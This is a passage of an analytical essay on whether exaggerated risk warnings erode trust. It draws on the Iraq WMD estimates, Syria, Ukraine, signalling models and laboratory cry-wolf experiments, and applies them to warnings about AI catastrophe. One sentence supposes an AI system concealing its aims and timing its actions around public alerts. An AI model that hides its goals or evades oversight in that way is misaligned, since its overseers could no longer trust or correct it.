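In November 1990 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer than almost anyone expected. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, later investigated the agencies' 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. Its *Case Study* calls what the agencies learned after the war a "humbling discovery" that had a major influence on every later assessment. The commission could read the agencies' documents and interviewed hundreds of officials, so it had the kind of evidence of overcorrection that is missing for the American estimates of Soviet missiles in the 1960s.

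The analysts had little reliable information about Iraq after 1991, so they started from its history. Saddam had used chemical weapons, hidden his programs and failed to account for old stocks. The analysts reasonably supposed that he still had weapons. But the commission found that this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption", and that analysts began to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons. Some took evidence against their view as a sign that Iraq was hiding things well.

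The aluminum tubes are the clearest example. Iraq said they were for rockets, and analysts called this a cover story. Iraq would have said so whether or not it was true, so the statement was not evidence either way, and analysts were wrong to count it as evidence of guilt. They also set aside real evidence that the tubes were for rockets. The tubes matched, in both dimensions and material, those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, which would be a strange coincidence if they were for something else. Team B had reasoned about Soviet submarine detection in much the same way.

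The agencies had been more careful earlier. In 1997 their joint nuclear committee judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb. It said it had no firm evidence that Iraq had started, and could not be certain whether it had. By 2002 most agencies had settled on a start date of about December 1998, when the inspectors left.

Lord Butler, who led the British inquiry, said in a statement that British judgments had tended to be "too influenced by past underestimates" (reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'*, 2004). According to his review, past overestimates had less influence, though both deserved equal attention.

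Butler's committee also found that readers came to mistake worst-case estimates for estimates of what Iraq actually had. The review accepted that it would have been irresponsible to send troops into battle assuming Iraq had no chemical weapons. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's assessments, usually described such estimates as worst cases at first, but later papers repeated the figures without saying so. Iraq's declarations of smaller stocks then looked false by comparison. The Iraq Inquiry's chapter *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002* quotes Butler's finding that the worst-case basis of these estimates was "not always declared as such".

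But missing a threat once does not have to lead to overestimating it later. The same chapter records that Butler's committee was impressed by Britain's assessments of Iraq's nuclear program, even though intelligence on that program had failed before 1991. These assessments stated where earlier ones had been wrong and why, and they discussed other explanations. The assessments of chemical and biological weapons did less of this and were worse, although those weapons are also easier to hide.

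Timing is another reason not to blame everything on the intelligence failure before 1991. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that unclassified American assessments were fairly reasonable until the October 2002 estimate. By then that failure was more than ten years old, so it cannot by itself explain a sudden change. It better explains why analysts accepted weak evidence once the September 11 attacks and the prospect of war had made Iraq urgent. For example, almost all the reporting on the mobile biological facilities came from a single informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

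### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, CIA officials told Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. The journalist Ron Suskind described the briefing in a book and read a passage from it on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. If there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a bomb, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". He added that the issue was not "our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence".

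Taken literally, this is not an exaggeration. Cheney said that the government should respond as if the danger were certain, not that the danger was likely. For minor responses, this gives the right answer, since questioning two scientists does far less harm than 1% of the loss from a nuclear attack. But someone who treats the danger as certain will accept harm from the response up to the size of the whole loss, a hundred times what a 1% risk justifies. The doctrine also gives no guidance when the response has dangers of its own. If there is a 1% chance that an invasion will put weapons in terrorists' hands, the same rule forbids the invasion.

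Stern and Wiener (2006) make a related criticism of the Iraq war in *Precaution Against Terrorism*. They describe the American strategy of 2002 as a precautionary one that required hostile states to prove they had no weapons of mass destruction or face attack. They want governments to formally review the risks before taking such action, as they already do for health and environmental rules.

Suskind told The American Prospect that Cheney's doctrine separated analysis from action and made "mere suspicion" enough to justify using American power. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) took a more cynical view. It argued that the doctrine served to justify ignoring unwelcome analysis, since nearly anything has a 1% chance of happening and the administration clearly did not respond to every such threat. The doctrine could have that effect whatever Cheney intended. If a 1% chance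 is enough to trigger the full response, an analyst who cuts an estimate from 60% to 5% does not change the response.

In his August speech, Cheney went beyond arguing for precaution and claimed certainty about the facts. He said that "the risks of inaction are far greater than the risk of action". Someone who thought Iraq probably had no weapons could honestly believe this if they thought an attack would be terrible enough. But he also said that there was "no doubt" Iraq had them, which is a claim about the evidence that the size of the danger cannot make true. He could have said that the intelligence was uncertain but the risk intolerable, and left listeners to weigh that risk against the consequences of a war. The London Review of Books (2004) pointed out that Tony Blair's case could also be put in the language of precaution.

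The doctrine does not show that Cheney was exaggerating for safety's sake. As Suskind reports it, the doctrine was about Pakistani scientists, and Suskind himself extends it to later policy. Cheney may have been certain. In the same speech he cited defectors and the error before 1991, when intelligence estimates had been too low, and admitted that intelligence was "an uncertain business". He used that error as a reason to be more confident that Iraq was dangerous, but it was at least as good a reason to be less confident in any estimate. The speech was threat inflation, but nothing on the public record shows that he believed less than he said.

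### Why leaders oversell intelligence

Leaders can ignore intelligence they dislike, yet they sometimes risk a scandal by trying to change it. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) explains this with an "oversell model." Leaders who commit themselves to a controversial policy need public support, and intelligence agencies are unusually persuasive because people assume they know secrets. Leaders therefore press the agencies to endorse the policy in public. Rovner tested the model on pairs of cases, including the Johnson administration on Vietnam, the Ford administration and Team B, and the American and British governments before the Iraq war. Domestic politics explained the pressure better than the personalities or organizations involved.

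Britain's September 2002 dossier fits this account well. The government wanted a public document to support its policy and, for the first time, asked the Joint Intelligence Committee to put its name to one. Butler found no deliberate distortion, but the dossier left out the committee's warnings about thin evidence, and the committee's authority gave the claims "more weight" than the intelligence could support. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a chapter of the Iraq Inquiry's report, quotes his view that the judgments went to, but not beyond, the "outer limits of the intelligence available".

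The evidence on pressure in Washington is mixed. The Silberman-Robb commission found no pressure on the weapons estimates, and the analysts it interviewed all denied altering their judgments. Rockefeller said officials had pressed analysts to link Iraq to the September 11 attacks. These claims concern different subjects, so both may be right. Rovner distinguishes direct pressure, such as threats and rewards, from tacit signals about what leaders want to hear. Analysts who had absorbed such signals might sincerely say that nobody had influenced them, so indirect pressure is hard to prove or rule out.

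Rovner's model does not require leaders to lie. A chapter published by the Cato Institute blames threat inflation more on deliberate deception than on honest error, and argues that analysts prefer to blame misperception because that diagnosis offers easy technical fixes. The Iraq inquiries found plenty of both misperception and salesmanship.

Rovner writes that episodes of politicization leave hostility and mutual mistrust between leaders and agencies for years. His claim is only about relations inside governments. The Syria and Ukraine cases help show whether the public and other countries also stopped believing American and British warnings.

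### The Syria vote of 2013

On August 21, 2013, a chemical attack killed hundreds of people in rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Eight days later the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle. This time the government published a short letter from the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee instead of a dossier. The chairman wrote that the Syrian government was "highly likely" to be responsible, but admitted that there was no obvious reason for it to launch such a large attack then. Cameron told the Commons that there was no 100% certainty about who was responsible and that members had to make a judgment.

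David Cameron lost the Commons vote on Syria by 285 to 272. He attributed the public's skepticism partly to Iraq, telling the House that "the well of public opinion was well and truly poisoned by the Iraq episode." Ed Miliband, the Labour leader, insisted that evidence should come before a decision, clearly alluding to 2003. The next day the American secretary of state, John Kerry, said his government had reviewed the intelligence repeatedly because it was mindful of the Iraq experience.

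The motion failed by 13 votes, so seven members changing sides would have reversed the result, and even a small effect from Iraq could have decided it. But Iraq may have influenced members without making them disbelieve the intelligence. Many who opposed the motion accepted that the Syrian government was probably guilty and asked what missile strikes would achieve. British soldiers were still fighting in Afghanistan, and Libya was in disorder two years after a British-backed intervention. Party tactics mattered too. Labour had proposed its own amendment, which would have left open the use of force under stricter conditions, and that also failed.

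In the terms used earlier, the warning kept much of its credibility but lost compliance. That should worry anyone tempted to exaggerate, because Cameron stated the evidence and its limits more honestly than Blair had, yet still faced distrust that began ten years earlier under another party's government. The danger was real. United Nations inspectors confirmed in September that rockets had carried the nerve agent sarin, though their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired them, and Syria agreed to surrender a chemical stockpile of about 1,300 metric tons.

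### The warnings about Ukraine

From late 2021, American and British officials warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. They released far more secret intelligence than usual, including Russian troop plans and alleged plots to stage a pretext for war. On February 3, 2022, State Department spokesman Ned Price said that Moscow planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack. Associated Press reporter Matt Lee asked for the evidence, and Price offered only his own statement. Lee told him, "I remember WMDs in Iraq," and said he also remembered assurances that Kabul would not fall.

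American officials expected the comparison with Iraq. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, argued that in 2003 the government had used intelligence to start a war, and now it was trying to stop one. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, made the same point to the Security Council on February 17. Officials who want a war gain from exaggerating a threat, and these officials were promising not to send troops, so this is a good argument about their motives, but it doesn't show that the intelligence was accurate.

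Iraq is a weaker explanation of why allied governments doubted the warning. The head of the French armed forces, General Thierry Burkhard, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had been right. French intelligence had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous" cost and that Russia had other options. He described a different reading of Russian intentions and did not mention Iraq. That reading was defensible, because Russia had massed troops near Ukraine the previous spring and then pulled some back, and its force was small for occupying a country of about 40 million people. The French were right about the cost but wrong to assume that Vladimir Putin saw it too, the same mirror-imaging that Team B had complained of.

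Ukraine's government had another reason, unrelated to Iraq, to play the warnings down. In late January, President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy.

The contrast between the allies also suggests that Iraq was not the main cause of doubts about the Ukraine warning. Britain had been as badly wrong about Iraq as the United States, but it had close access to American intelligence and supported the warning from the start. France had opposed the Iraq war and doubted the warning. Differences in access to the evidence and in views of Russia explain this pattern at least as well as different memories of 2003. The public failure over Iraq had also not made American and British analysts too cautious to raise an alarm.

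On February 2 the White House press secretary, Jen Psaki, said she had stopped calling an invasion "imminent" because the word implied that Washington knew Putin had decided to invade. President Biden first said he was convinced Putin had decided on February 18, six days before Russia invaded.

Disclosing intelligence did not deter Putin, and it did not persuade the French and German governments in time. It probably made Russia's pretexts less believable, since officials had described them in advance, and it helped the allies respond quickly once the invasion began. But disclosure alone does not make a warning trustworthy. In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the Security Council satellite photographs and played intercepted conversations, and nobody had told him that the agencies had serious doubts about Curveball. In 2022 outsiders could check more of the evidence.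 Commercial satellites photographed the Russian camps, and people near the border posted videos of tanks. Outsiders could not check the alleged film plot, which was the claim that provoked Lee.

The warning also succeeded because the invasion happened soon afterward and in plain view. If Putin had called it off in the last week, perhaps because the disclosures had spoiled his plans, the evidence for the warning would have been just as strong, but many people would have remembered it as another false alarm like the one about Iraq's weapons.

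Being right improved the agencies' standing, at least among governments that had doubted them. Burkhard publicly conceded that they had been right, and the head of French military intelligence left his post within weeks. The extent of that trust is hard to judge, because the agencies had also misjudged the war itself. American officials expected Kyiv to fall quickly, and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, told the Senate in March 2022 that he had wrongly doubted Ukrainians' will to fight. Months earlier the agencies had made the opposite mistake about the Afghan army. Underestimating Ukraine may have been another overcorrection, though nobody has shown that the earlier error caused the later one.

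A good record also does little to persuade listeners who distrust the warner's motives. The Russian government knew better than any other that the Americans had been right when they warned it would invade Ukraine. On March 7, 2024, the American embassy in Moscow warned that extremists planned to attack large gatherings, including concerts. Putin publicly dismissed such Western warnings as blackmail. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow.

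## Models of how listeners discount a warner who exaggerates

The historical cases cannot isolate the effect of exaggeration, so economists and statisticians have studied it with simplified models. In most of these models, a speaker knows more about a danger than the listeners do, and the listeners interpret each warning using what they know about the speaker. The models show how much a sensible listener should discount an exaggerator's warnings and whether exaggeration could work on such a listener, but they do not establish how real people behave.

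### A worked example

Suppose an adviser warns a town about a series of unrelated hazards. On nine occasions out of ten the adviser privately thinks that a disaster is 3% likely, and on the tenth 30%. To be safe, the adviser says "30%" every time. Townspeople who learn of this habit can no longer tell the two kinds of occasion apart, so when they hear "30%" they should believe the average of the adviser's real estimates:

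0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 30% = 5.7%

If listeners protect themselves only against risks above 10%, they now ignore every warning, including the one in ten where the risk really is 30%. Honest reports would have led them to act on that one.

Suppose protection costs 10 and the loss is 100. Across 100 occasions, honest reports would lead the town to protect itself ten times, spending 100 to prevent an average of 300 in losses, for a net saving of 200. If the warner always exaggerated, townspeople who caught on would ignore the warnings and save nothing. Those who never caught on would do even worse, paying 1,000 to prevent an average of 570 in losses.

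Exaggeration can still get more action than honesty from listeners who have learned to discount it, but only if their threshold for acting falls in a narrow range. Suppose the town acts on any risk above 5%. It discounts a warning of "30%" to 5.7% and acts every time, whereas it would not act on an honest 3%. Always saying 30% produces more action than honesty when the threshold is between 3% and 5.7%, and less when it is between 5.7% and 30%.

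The adviser could exaggerate less often. If the town knows that the adviser inflates 28 of the 90 small risks to "30%", the average risk behind a "30%" warning is 10.1%, and people still act on it. They protect themselves 38 times instead of 10, but their net saving falls from 200 to 4. One more inflated warning lowers the average to 9.9%, and the town stops responding. An adviser who cares only about getting people to act, and whose real estimates nobody can see, will always be tempted to add that extra warning.

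### Why broad categories survive and exact numbers do not

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. The sender's interests differ somewhat from the receiver's, and lying carries no penalty. They proved that the sender will reveal only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and that under certain further conditions the receiver does better as their interests become more alike.

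Lecture notes by Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4*, give a simple case of how listeners' discounting can lead a speaker to exaggerate more. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Listeners want their response to match the risk, while the speaker wants them to respond as if it were ten percentage points higher. If listeners took numbers at face value, a speaker who believed 25% would say 35%. Listeners would learn to subtract ten, so the speaker would say 45%, and so on until the numbers were uninformative.

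The speaker can still credibly use two broad categories, "low" for risks under 30% and "high" for the rest. Listeners respond to "low" as if the risk were 15% and to "high" as if it were 65%. A speaker who believes the risk is 25% wants listeners to respond as if it were 35%. "Low" falls 20 points short and "high" overshoots by 30, so the speaker honestly says "low". Under Wolitzky's equations, three categories are possible if the speaker's bias is five points, with boundaries at about 13% and 47%. If the bias is 25 points or more, no categories are credible. The categories also get wider as the risk rises, so this kind of speaker is least precise about the highest risks.

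This hurts the speaker too. If we measure the speaker's loss as the square of the distance between the listeners' response and the response the speaker wants, a speaker with a ten-point bias loses about four times as much on average as one whom listeners could trust to be honest. Exaggeration helps the speaker only while listeners do not expect it.

When listeners can only act or not act, a speaker who wants action whatever the risk conveys nothing. But such a speaker may still be able to compare two dangers. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two products and does not care which one sells, so the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. Saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. In the same way, a campaigner who always wants more precaution might be believed about which of two risks is worse. But even a slight preference for one product would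 give the seller a reason to lie.

### How exaggerators hurt honest warners

Listeners often don't know who is exaggerating. Suppose that in the worked example some advisers always say 30% and the rest are honest. Once exaggerators make up more than about 32% of advisers, a "30%" from an adviser the town doesn't know implies a risk below 10%, so the town ignores honest advisers too.

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) analyzes how such discounting affects honest advisers. In its model, an adviser receives a fairly accurate signal about which of two equally likely situations is real. A good adviser wants what the listener wants, while a biased one always pushes the listener in the same direction. If we call the situation the biased adviser favors "dangerous" and the other "safe", that adviser is an alarmist.

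Suppose an adviser's signal is right 90% of the time, and the listener initially thinks danger is 50% likely and the adviser is equally likely to be good or biased. Good advisers report their signal truthfully, and biased ones always warn. After a warning, the listener should put the chance of danger at 63%, compared with 90% if the adviser were certainly good. Only a good adviser would give a reassurance, so the listener should treat it as an honest report and put the chance of danger at 10%.

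A warning damages the adviser's reputation even when it is right. If the danger turns out to be real, the listener's confidence that the adviser is good falls from 50% to 47%, because alarmists warn of real dangers slightly more reliably than honest advisers do. After a false alarm, confidence falls to 9%. A good adviser who wants people to listen in future therefore has a reason to call a dangerous situation safe. Morris proved that if the adviser cares enough about being heard in future, advice carries no information, even though the good adviser only wants the listener to decide well. The reluctance to warn that Caviola and colleagues found in experiments could be partly a sensible response to such suspicion.

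Morris also found that listeners' vigilance has benefits, because biased advisers moderate their advice to protect their reputations and listeners learn which advisers are biased. Whether these benefits outweigh the harm from honest advisers keeping quiet depends on the model's parameters. Exaggerators still harm others in the model, because an honest adviser would have no reason to keep quiet if nobody suspected advisers of alarmism.

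Experts' advice can be imprecise even when they have no bias toward alarm. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) models experts who want to appear well informed and whose clients judge them by comparing their advice with what happened. Such an expert can credibly convey which way the evidence points but not how strongly. An audience might then learn that the expert is worried, but not whether the expert thinks the risk is 5% or 30%.

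### When false alarms wear listeners out

The villagers in the fable did not analyze the boy's motives. They simply got tired of running up the hill. Roulston and Smith modeled people like them, who comply less as the false alarm ratio rises even though every forecast is honest and calibrated. In the simplest version, the forecasts fall evenly between 0 and 100%, and the share of people who comply equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn. A forecaster who warns at 20% gets 20% compliance, and one who waits for 60% gets 60%. Waiting means staying silent before some real disasters, but more people act on the warnings that remain. The threshold that minimizes average losses is

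*p*\* = (2*c* + √(4*c*² − 6*c* + 3)) / 3

where *c* is the simple cost-loss threshold, *C*/*L*.

If *c* is 1%, *p*\* is about 58%. With a potential loss of 100, a town without warnings loses 50 on an average occasion. A 1% warning threshold, which would be right if everyone complied, reduces this only to 49.5 because hardly anyone responds. A 58% threshold reduces it to 31. With full compliance, a 1% threshold would bring the average down to about 1.

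These listeners are implausibly harsh, since at a 1% threshold only one person in a hundred acts on warnings, even though about half of them come true. Roulston and Smith therefore also tried a milder version, in which compliance equals the warning threshold raised to a power λ. When λ is 0, everyone always complies, and higher values mean less patience with false alarms. At a λ of about 0.2, a forecaster who warns at a 1% threshold still gets 40% compliance. Even then, raising the threshold to 30% cuts average costs by more than half if confident forecasts are fairly common.

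Choosing a better threshold can help very little when the event is rare. It reduces costs by less than 5% if people respond only to near-certain warnings and the forecaster is almost never near certain. The UK Met Office issued its early warnings of severe weather at a probability of 60%, which Roulston and Smith calculated would suit a public with a λ of perhaps more than 3.

This model gives a reason to warn less often than the simple threshold recommends, whereas someone who announces 3% risks as if they were 30% warns more often. But a forecaster who waited for 58% would never mention a danger that stays at 5%, however terrible. Raising the threshold is useful for storms, whose probabilities rise as they approach, but much less useful for a danger that may never look likely in advance.

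### An agency that guards its reputation

The World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency but cannot make governments act on it. Alizamir, De Véricourt and Wang (2020) said in *COVID-19*, an interview about the pandemic, that the organization's credibility may be its only resource. They had built a model of an agency in this position, which warns repeatedly and has to consider how each warning will affect the next.

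In each round, the agency privately receives early information about a possible disaster and decides what to tell a government, which has no information of its own. The government then decides whether to take precautions. After the disaster happens or doesn't, the government compares the outcome with the warning and revises the agency's reputation, which is the government's belief that the agency's information is accurate. The agency carries this reputation into the next round.

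Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang (2020), in *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, solved for the agency's best policy:

| Agency's reputation | Best policy | How the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Play the risk down | More downplaying as reputation improves |
| Moderate | Disclose everything | None within this range |
| High | Sometimes exaggerate | More exaggeration as reputation gets worse |

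The agency distorts its information to build its future reputation. When trust is low, a warning will probably not lead to precautions, but it can still become another embarrassing false alarm. Playing down the risk gives up little protection now, and there is more to lose as trust returns. When trust is high, the agency's warnings would persuade the government even if they included some weaker cases, much as the town kept responding to an adviser who inflated 28 small risks.

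More surprisingly, a trusted agency exaggerates more as its reputation slips, instead of becoming more careful. This is likely because, once the government knows that some warnings cover weak cases, a false alarm is weaker evidence that the agency's information is bad. Exaggeration then limits the damage that false alarms do to the agency's reputation for accuracy.

This is the best theoretical support for exaggerating, but it does not cover a researcher who privately puts the risk at 5% and says 30%. The model uses "Bayesian persuasion", in which the speaker commits in advance to a rule for turning information into messages, and listeners know the rule. Wolitzky notes that this assumption is often inappropriate. The government in the model always knows the agency's policy, and the agency's reputation is for accuracy, not honesty. A speaker caught secretly exaggerating risks losing both reputations.

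The WHO's history broadly resembles the model. Critics accused it of exaggerating when it declared an emergency over the fairly mild H1N1 flu of 2009, then of downplaying the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014, when it declared an emergency too late. In the model, an agency that had lost trust over the flu would play down the next threat. But de Véricourt acknowledges in *Warning against a pandemic* that the WHO may simply have misread limited early evidence both times. Critics also alleged that it was protecting drug companies during the flu and European mining interests during the Ebola outbreak, though de Véricourt wrote that no definitive evidence of conflicts of interest had emerged. He added that only careful statistical studies could confirm the model.

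### When an adversary watches the alerts

A terrorist who hears a public alert may postpone an attack, whereas a forecast does not change a storm's course. When an alert works in this way, the public sees that nothing happened, concludes that the alert was false and pays less attention to the next one.

Bakshi and Pinker (2018), in *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations*, modeled terrorism warnings as a contest over time between a government and a terrorist. Even when the government is competent and not playing politics, the prospect of false alarms leads either to long stretches of unbroken warning or to more attacks while the alert level is low. Bakshi and Pinker recommend that governments decide on warnings and security deployments separately. Pinker's earlier paper, *An Analysis of Short-Term Responses to Threats of Terrorism* (2007), compared the two tools. Warnings are cheap,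 but false alarms make them less effective. Trained guards are expensive and can protect only particular places, but they can stop an attack directly. Deploying guards without announcing an alert costs money but does not put the government's credibility at risk.

*Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) models an expert who warns about attacks that an enemy can delay to discredit the expert. The delays tire the audience, but they also make false alarms so frequent that the expert is less tempted to add exaggerated ones. Sometimes the expert and the audience are both better off if the expert can exaggerate, because this leads to more defensive action and persuades the enemy to wait longer. That benefit depends on an enemy who reacts to warnings, so it doesn't support exaggerating hazards that don't react, such as floods.

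A warning can prevent the event that would have proved it right even when there is no enemy to deter. *A Model of Crisis Management* (Li and Zhou, 2020) describes a government that people will blame whatever it does. If it acts forcefully and contains a crisis, people doubt that the costly response was necessary. If it does little, they blame it for letting the crisis get worse. The government of the first society to face a crisis can escape some of this blame if another society faces the same crisis later, because people can then see what might have happened to them.

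### Which assumptions hold for AI catastrophe

The worked example and Sobel and Crawford's result apply fairly well to warnings about AI, because neither requires earlier warnings to have failed. Listeners only need a rough idea of how the speaker's aims differ from their own. A legislator who hears "30%" from someone who would want action at 1% has reason to discount the figure immediately. The models also assume that speakers know more than listeners, which fits at least the case of researchers talking to legislators. But legislators are unlikely to know the size of the speaker's bias as precisely as the models require, and if they overestimate it, they will discount an honest 30% too.

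The reputation models need repeated events with visible outcomes, because listeners learn little about a warner from one warning that comes to nothing. A prediction of human extinction can be tested at most once, and if it comes true, nobody is left to credit the forecaster. If extinction doesn't happen, people can argue indefinitely over whether precautions prevented it or the danger never existed. Li and Zhou's partial remedy doesn't apply either, because no other population will face the same crisis afterward.

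Events are unlikely to expose someone who exaggerates the risk of extinction. That makes exaggerating safer for the speaker, but listeners can work this out too. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) shows that people become credible by being reliable over a long period, and that they can eventually benefit from using that reputation to deceive. A warning about extinction is an obvious time to do so. In the last round of Morris's model, when reputation no longer matters, the biased adviser always raises the alarm and the listener discounts it. Listeners therefore have a reason to doubt anyone they think accepts the argument that, because extinction is final, there is no point in saving credibility for afterward.

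Listeners can also check a forecaster's smaller predictions. Forecasters who warn about extinction often predict, for instance, what AI systems will be able to do within a year, and the outcomes of such predictions become public repeatedly. The reputation models apply much better to these predictions, and trust that a forecaster earns or loses on them may carry over to the larger claim. Listeners can also compare experts without waiting for any event. In some of the models Wolitzky covers, several informed speakers all tell the truth because listeners would respond to any disagreement in a way that none of the speakers wants. Wolitzky calls this condition "not necessarily a realistic assumption". Still, agreement between experts with opposite interests is better evidence than agreement among allies.

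Only some AI scenarios involve an adversary like Bakshi and Pinker's. A terrorist planning to use AI might hear an alert and wait, and so might an AI system concealing its aims, but an accident involves no adversary who could do so.

In all of these models except Roulston and Smith's, listeners calculate as a statistician would. Real audiences may fail to notice exaggeration for years, or may punish an honest estimate of 5% as severely as an inflated one of 30%. Roulston and Smith's λ is meant to capture how quickly people tire of false alarms, but they wrote that its value was poorly understood.

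## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and trust

In a laboratory, researchers can give randomly chosen groups different numbers of false alarms and then compare how they respond to the same warning. In experiments he described in a 1984 book, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with painful shocks and then called the shocks off. Every false alarm lowered trust in the alerts, according to Nautilus, a science magazine. A fall in trust or response caused by earlier false alarms is called the cry-wolf effect. Later experimenters have used small sums of money instead of shocks, so they can also measure how much protection people buy.

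### Too many warnings about icy roads

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested Roulston and Smith's idea that forecasters can get more people to respond by warning less often. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the full results. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 simulated nights. Each night they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature, then either paid $1,000 in play money to salt the roads or risked a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting therefore made sense whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

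A computer program also advised some students whether to salt, recommending it when the chance of freezing was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the student. About half of these students also saw the probability itself. The table gives averages for everyone who received advice. The compliance score compares their choices with those of a control group that got no advice, so 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

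| Program recommended salt from | Nights with that advice (of 60) | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed (of 18) | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The program set at 10% behaved like an overcautious adviser. It didn't misstate any probabilities, but it told students to buy protection that on average cost more than it saved. Students trusted it least, and its advice influenced them much less than advice from the program set at 20%. They trusted the program set at 40% as much as any other, but its advice had no influence, perhaps because it missed most of the freezes.

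These effects are modest. Trust differed by only about 0.4 points on the six-point scale between the most and least alarm-prone programs, and the control group rated its trust in the plain forecasts at 2.37. Participants therefore trusted the over-warning program about as much as a forecast with no advice, but less than they would have trusted a program with better advice. The experiment also tested only a narrow range of false alarm ratios. Someone who warns of 5% risks should expect a ratio of about 95%, and the experiment cannot show how a ratio that high affects trust.

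Adding a probability to the advice helped more than cutting false alarms. Among students who saw only advice, raising the program's threshold from 20% to 30% had no statistically significant effect on trust, compliance or decision quality. Keeping the threshold at 20% and showing the probability raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost of a decision from $1,050 to $991. The evidence is weaker for trust, which rose by 0.41 points with the probability (marginally significant) and by 0.27 points with the higher threshold (not significant).

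In an earlier experiment in LeClerc's dissertation, a program gave students only advice, and almost 60% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms. On average, students followed the advice for three nights before giving up on it. Telling them how the program worked, and that following it would pay in the long run, made no difference. When a run of poor forecasts came first, trust did not recover after the forecasts improved.

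Advice without a probability was useful in one situation. It got students to protect themselves when the risk was low but still high enough to justify the cost. This gives some support to the worry that people won't act on a small number alone, which can motivate exaggeration. But the students who saw both the advice and the true probability made the best decisions. A researcher who believes that AI catastrophe is 5% likely could similarly say "5%, and that is high enough to act on", without exaggerating.

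### How quickly advice wears out

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, measured how fast people stop following forecasts that turn out wrong. By "equivocate" they mean giving a probability instead of a flat recommendation. In each of 100 rounds, 240 students could risk losing 100 tokens or pay a fixed cost to be safe. The cost was 75 tokens for half the students and 25 for the rest. The computer's forecasts were always honest. Depending on the group, students saw the probability of a loss, a recommendation based on that probability, both, or neither.

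When protection cost 75 tokens, most students took the risk unless a forecast gave them a reason not to. The table shows how often they bought protection in rounds where the risk was above 75% and protection was worthwhile.

| What students saw | Share who bought protection when it was worthwhile |
|---|---|
| No forecast | 22% |
| Recommendation only | 62% |
| Probability only | 88% |
| Both | 82% |

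Results were similar when protection cost 25 tokens and students usually bought it. Recommendations to go without it persuaded 68% of students, and probabilities persuaded 94%. Bare recommendations did better only when they matched what most students would have done anyway.

Students also became less willing to depart from their habit as they saw more forecasts turn out wrong. Bolton and Katok estimate that each wrong forecast cut the odds that a student would follow the next such forecast by about 5% if the student saw probabilities, and by about 9% if the student saw only recommendations. After ten wrong forecasts, a student who at first followed three in four of these forecasts would follow about 64% with probabilities and 54% with only recommendations. Students also got better at the game with practice, which partly offset this effect.

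"Cry wolf" is a loose name for this effect, because Bolton and Katok counted every forecast that hindsight proved wrong, including misses, where students were advised to take a risk that ended in a loss. Their calculations imply that the risks were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If so, a student would see about 28 misses and 3 false alarms in the 75-token game, and about 3 misses and 28 false alarms in the 25-token game. Compliance fell somewhat faster in the 75-token game, so misses seem to have reduced it at least as much as false alarms did.

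A second study, with 118 students at another university, tested whether an explanation could replace the number. Some students learned exactly how the computer turned probabilities into recommendations. The explanation slightly reduced the damage from wrong forecasts but did not make students significantly more likely to follow the advice. People apparently need to see how uncertain each forecast is, and a general assurance that uncertainty has been taken into account is not enough.

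### When the probabilities are inflated

Those experiments used true probabilities. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, came closer to testing exaggeration by showing some participants inflated ones. They recruited 2,000 people in the United Kingdom for an online game lasting ten seasons. In each season, participants had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if extreme weather occurred. Before each season, they saw a forecast and stated the most they would pay for full protection. The forecast included a warning whenever it gave a probability of extreme weather of 60% or more.

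The real risk varied between 15% and 85%. One group saw accurate forecasts. For a second group, the computer added 45 percentage points to every risk of 40% or less, so that 15% appeared as 60% and 40% as 85%. The computer also understated the two highest risks for this group, so the experiment doesn't test exaggeration alone. A third group saw forecasts that mostly understated the danger. Nobody knew how accurate their forecasts were, but they could see each season's outcome. During the first nine seasons, false alarms made up 48% of the second group's forecasts and 13% of the first group's. In the tenth season everyone saw accurate forecasts, so the researchers could compare how the groups responded.

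| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Offer after a warning in season ten | Offer with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
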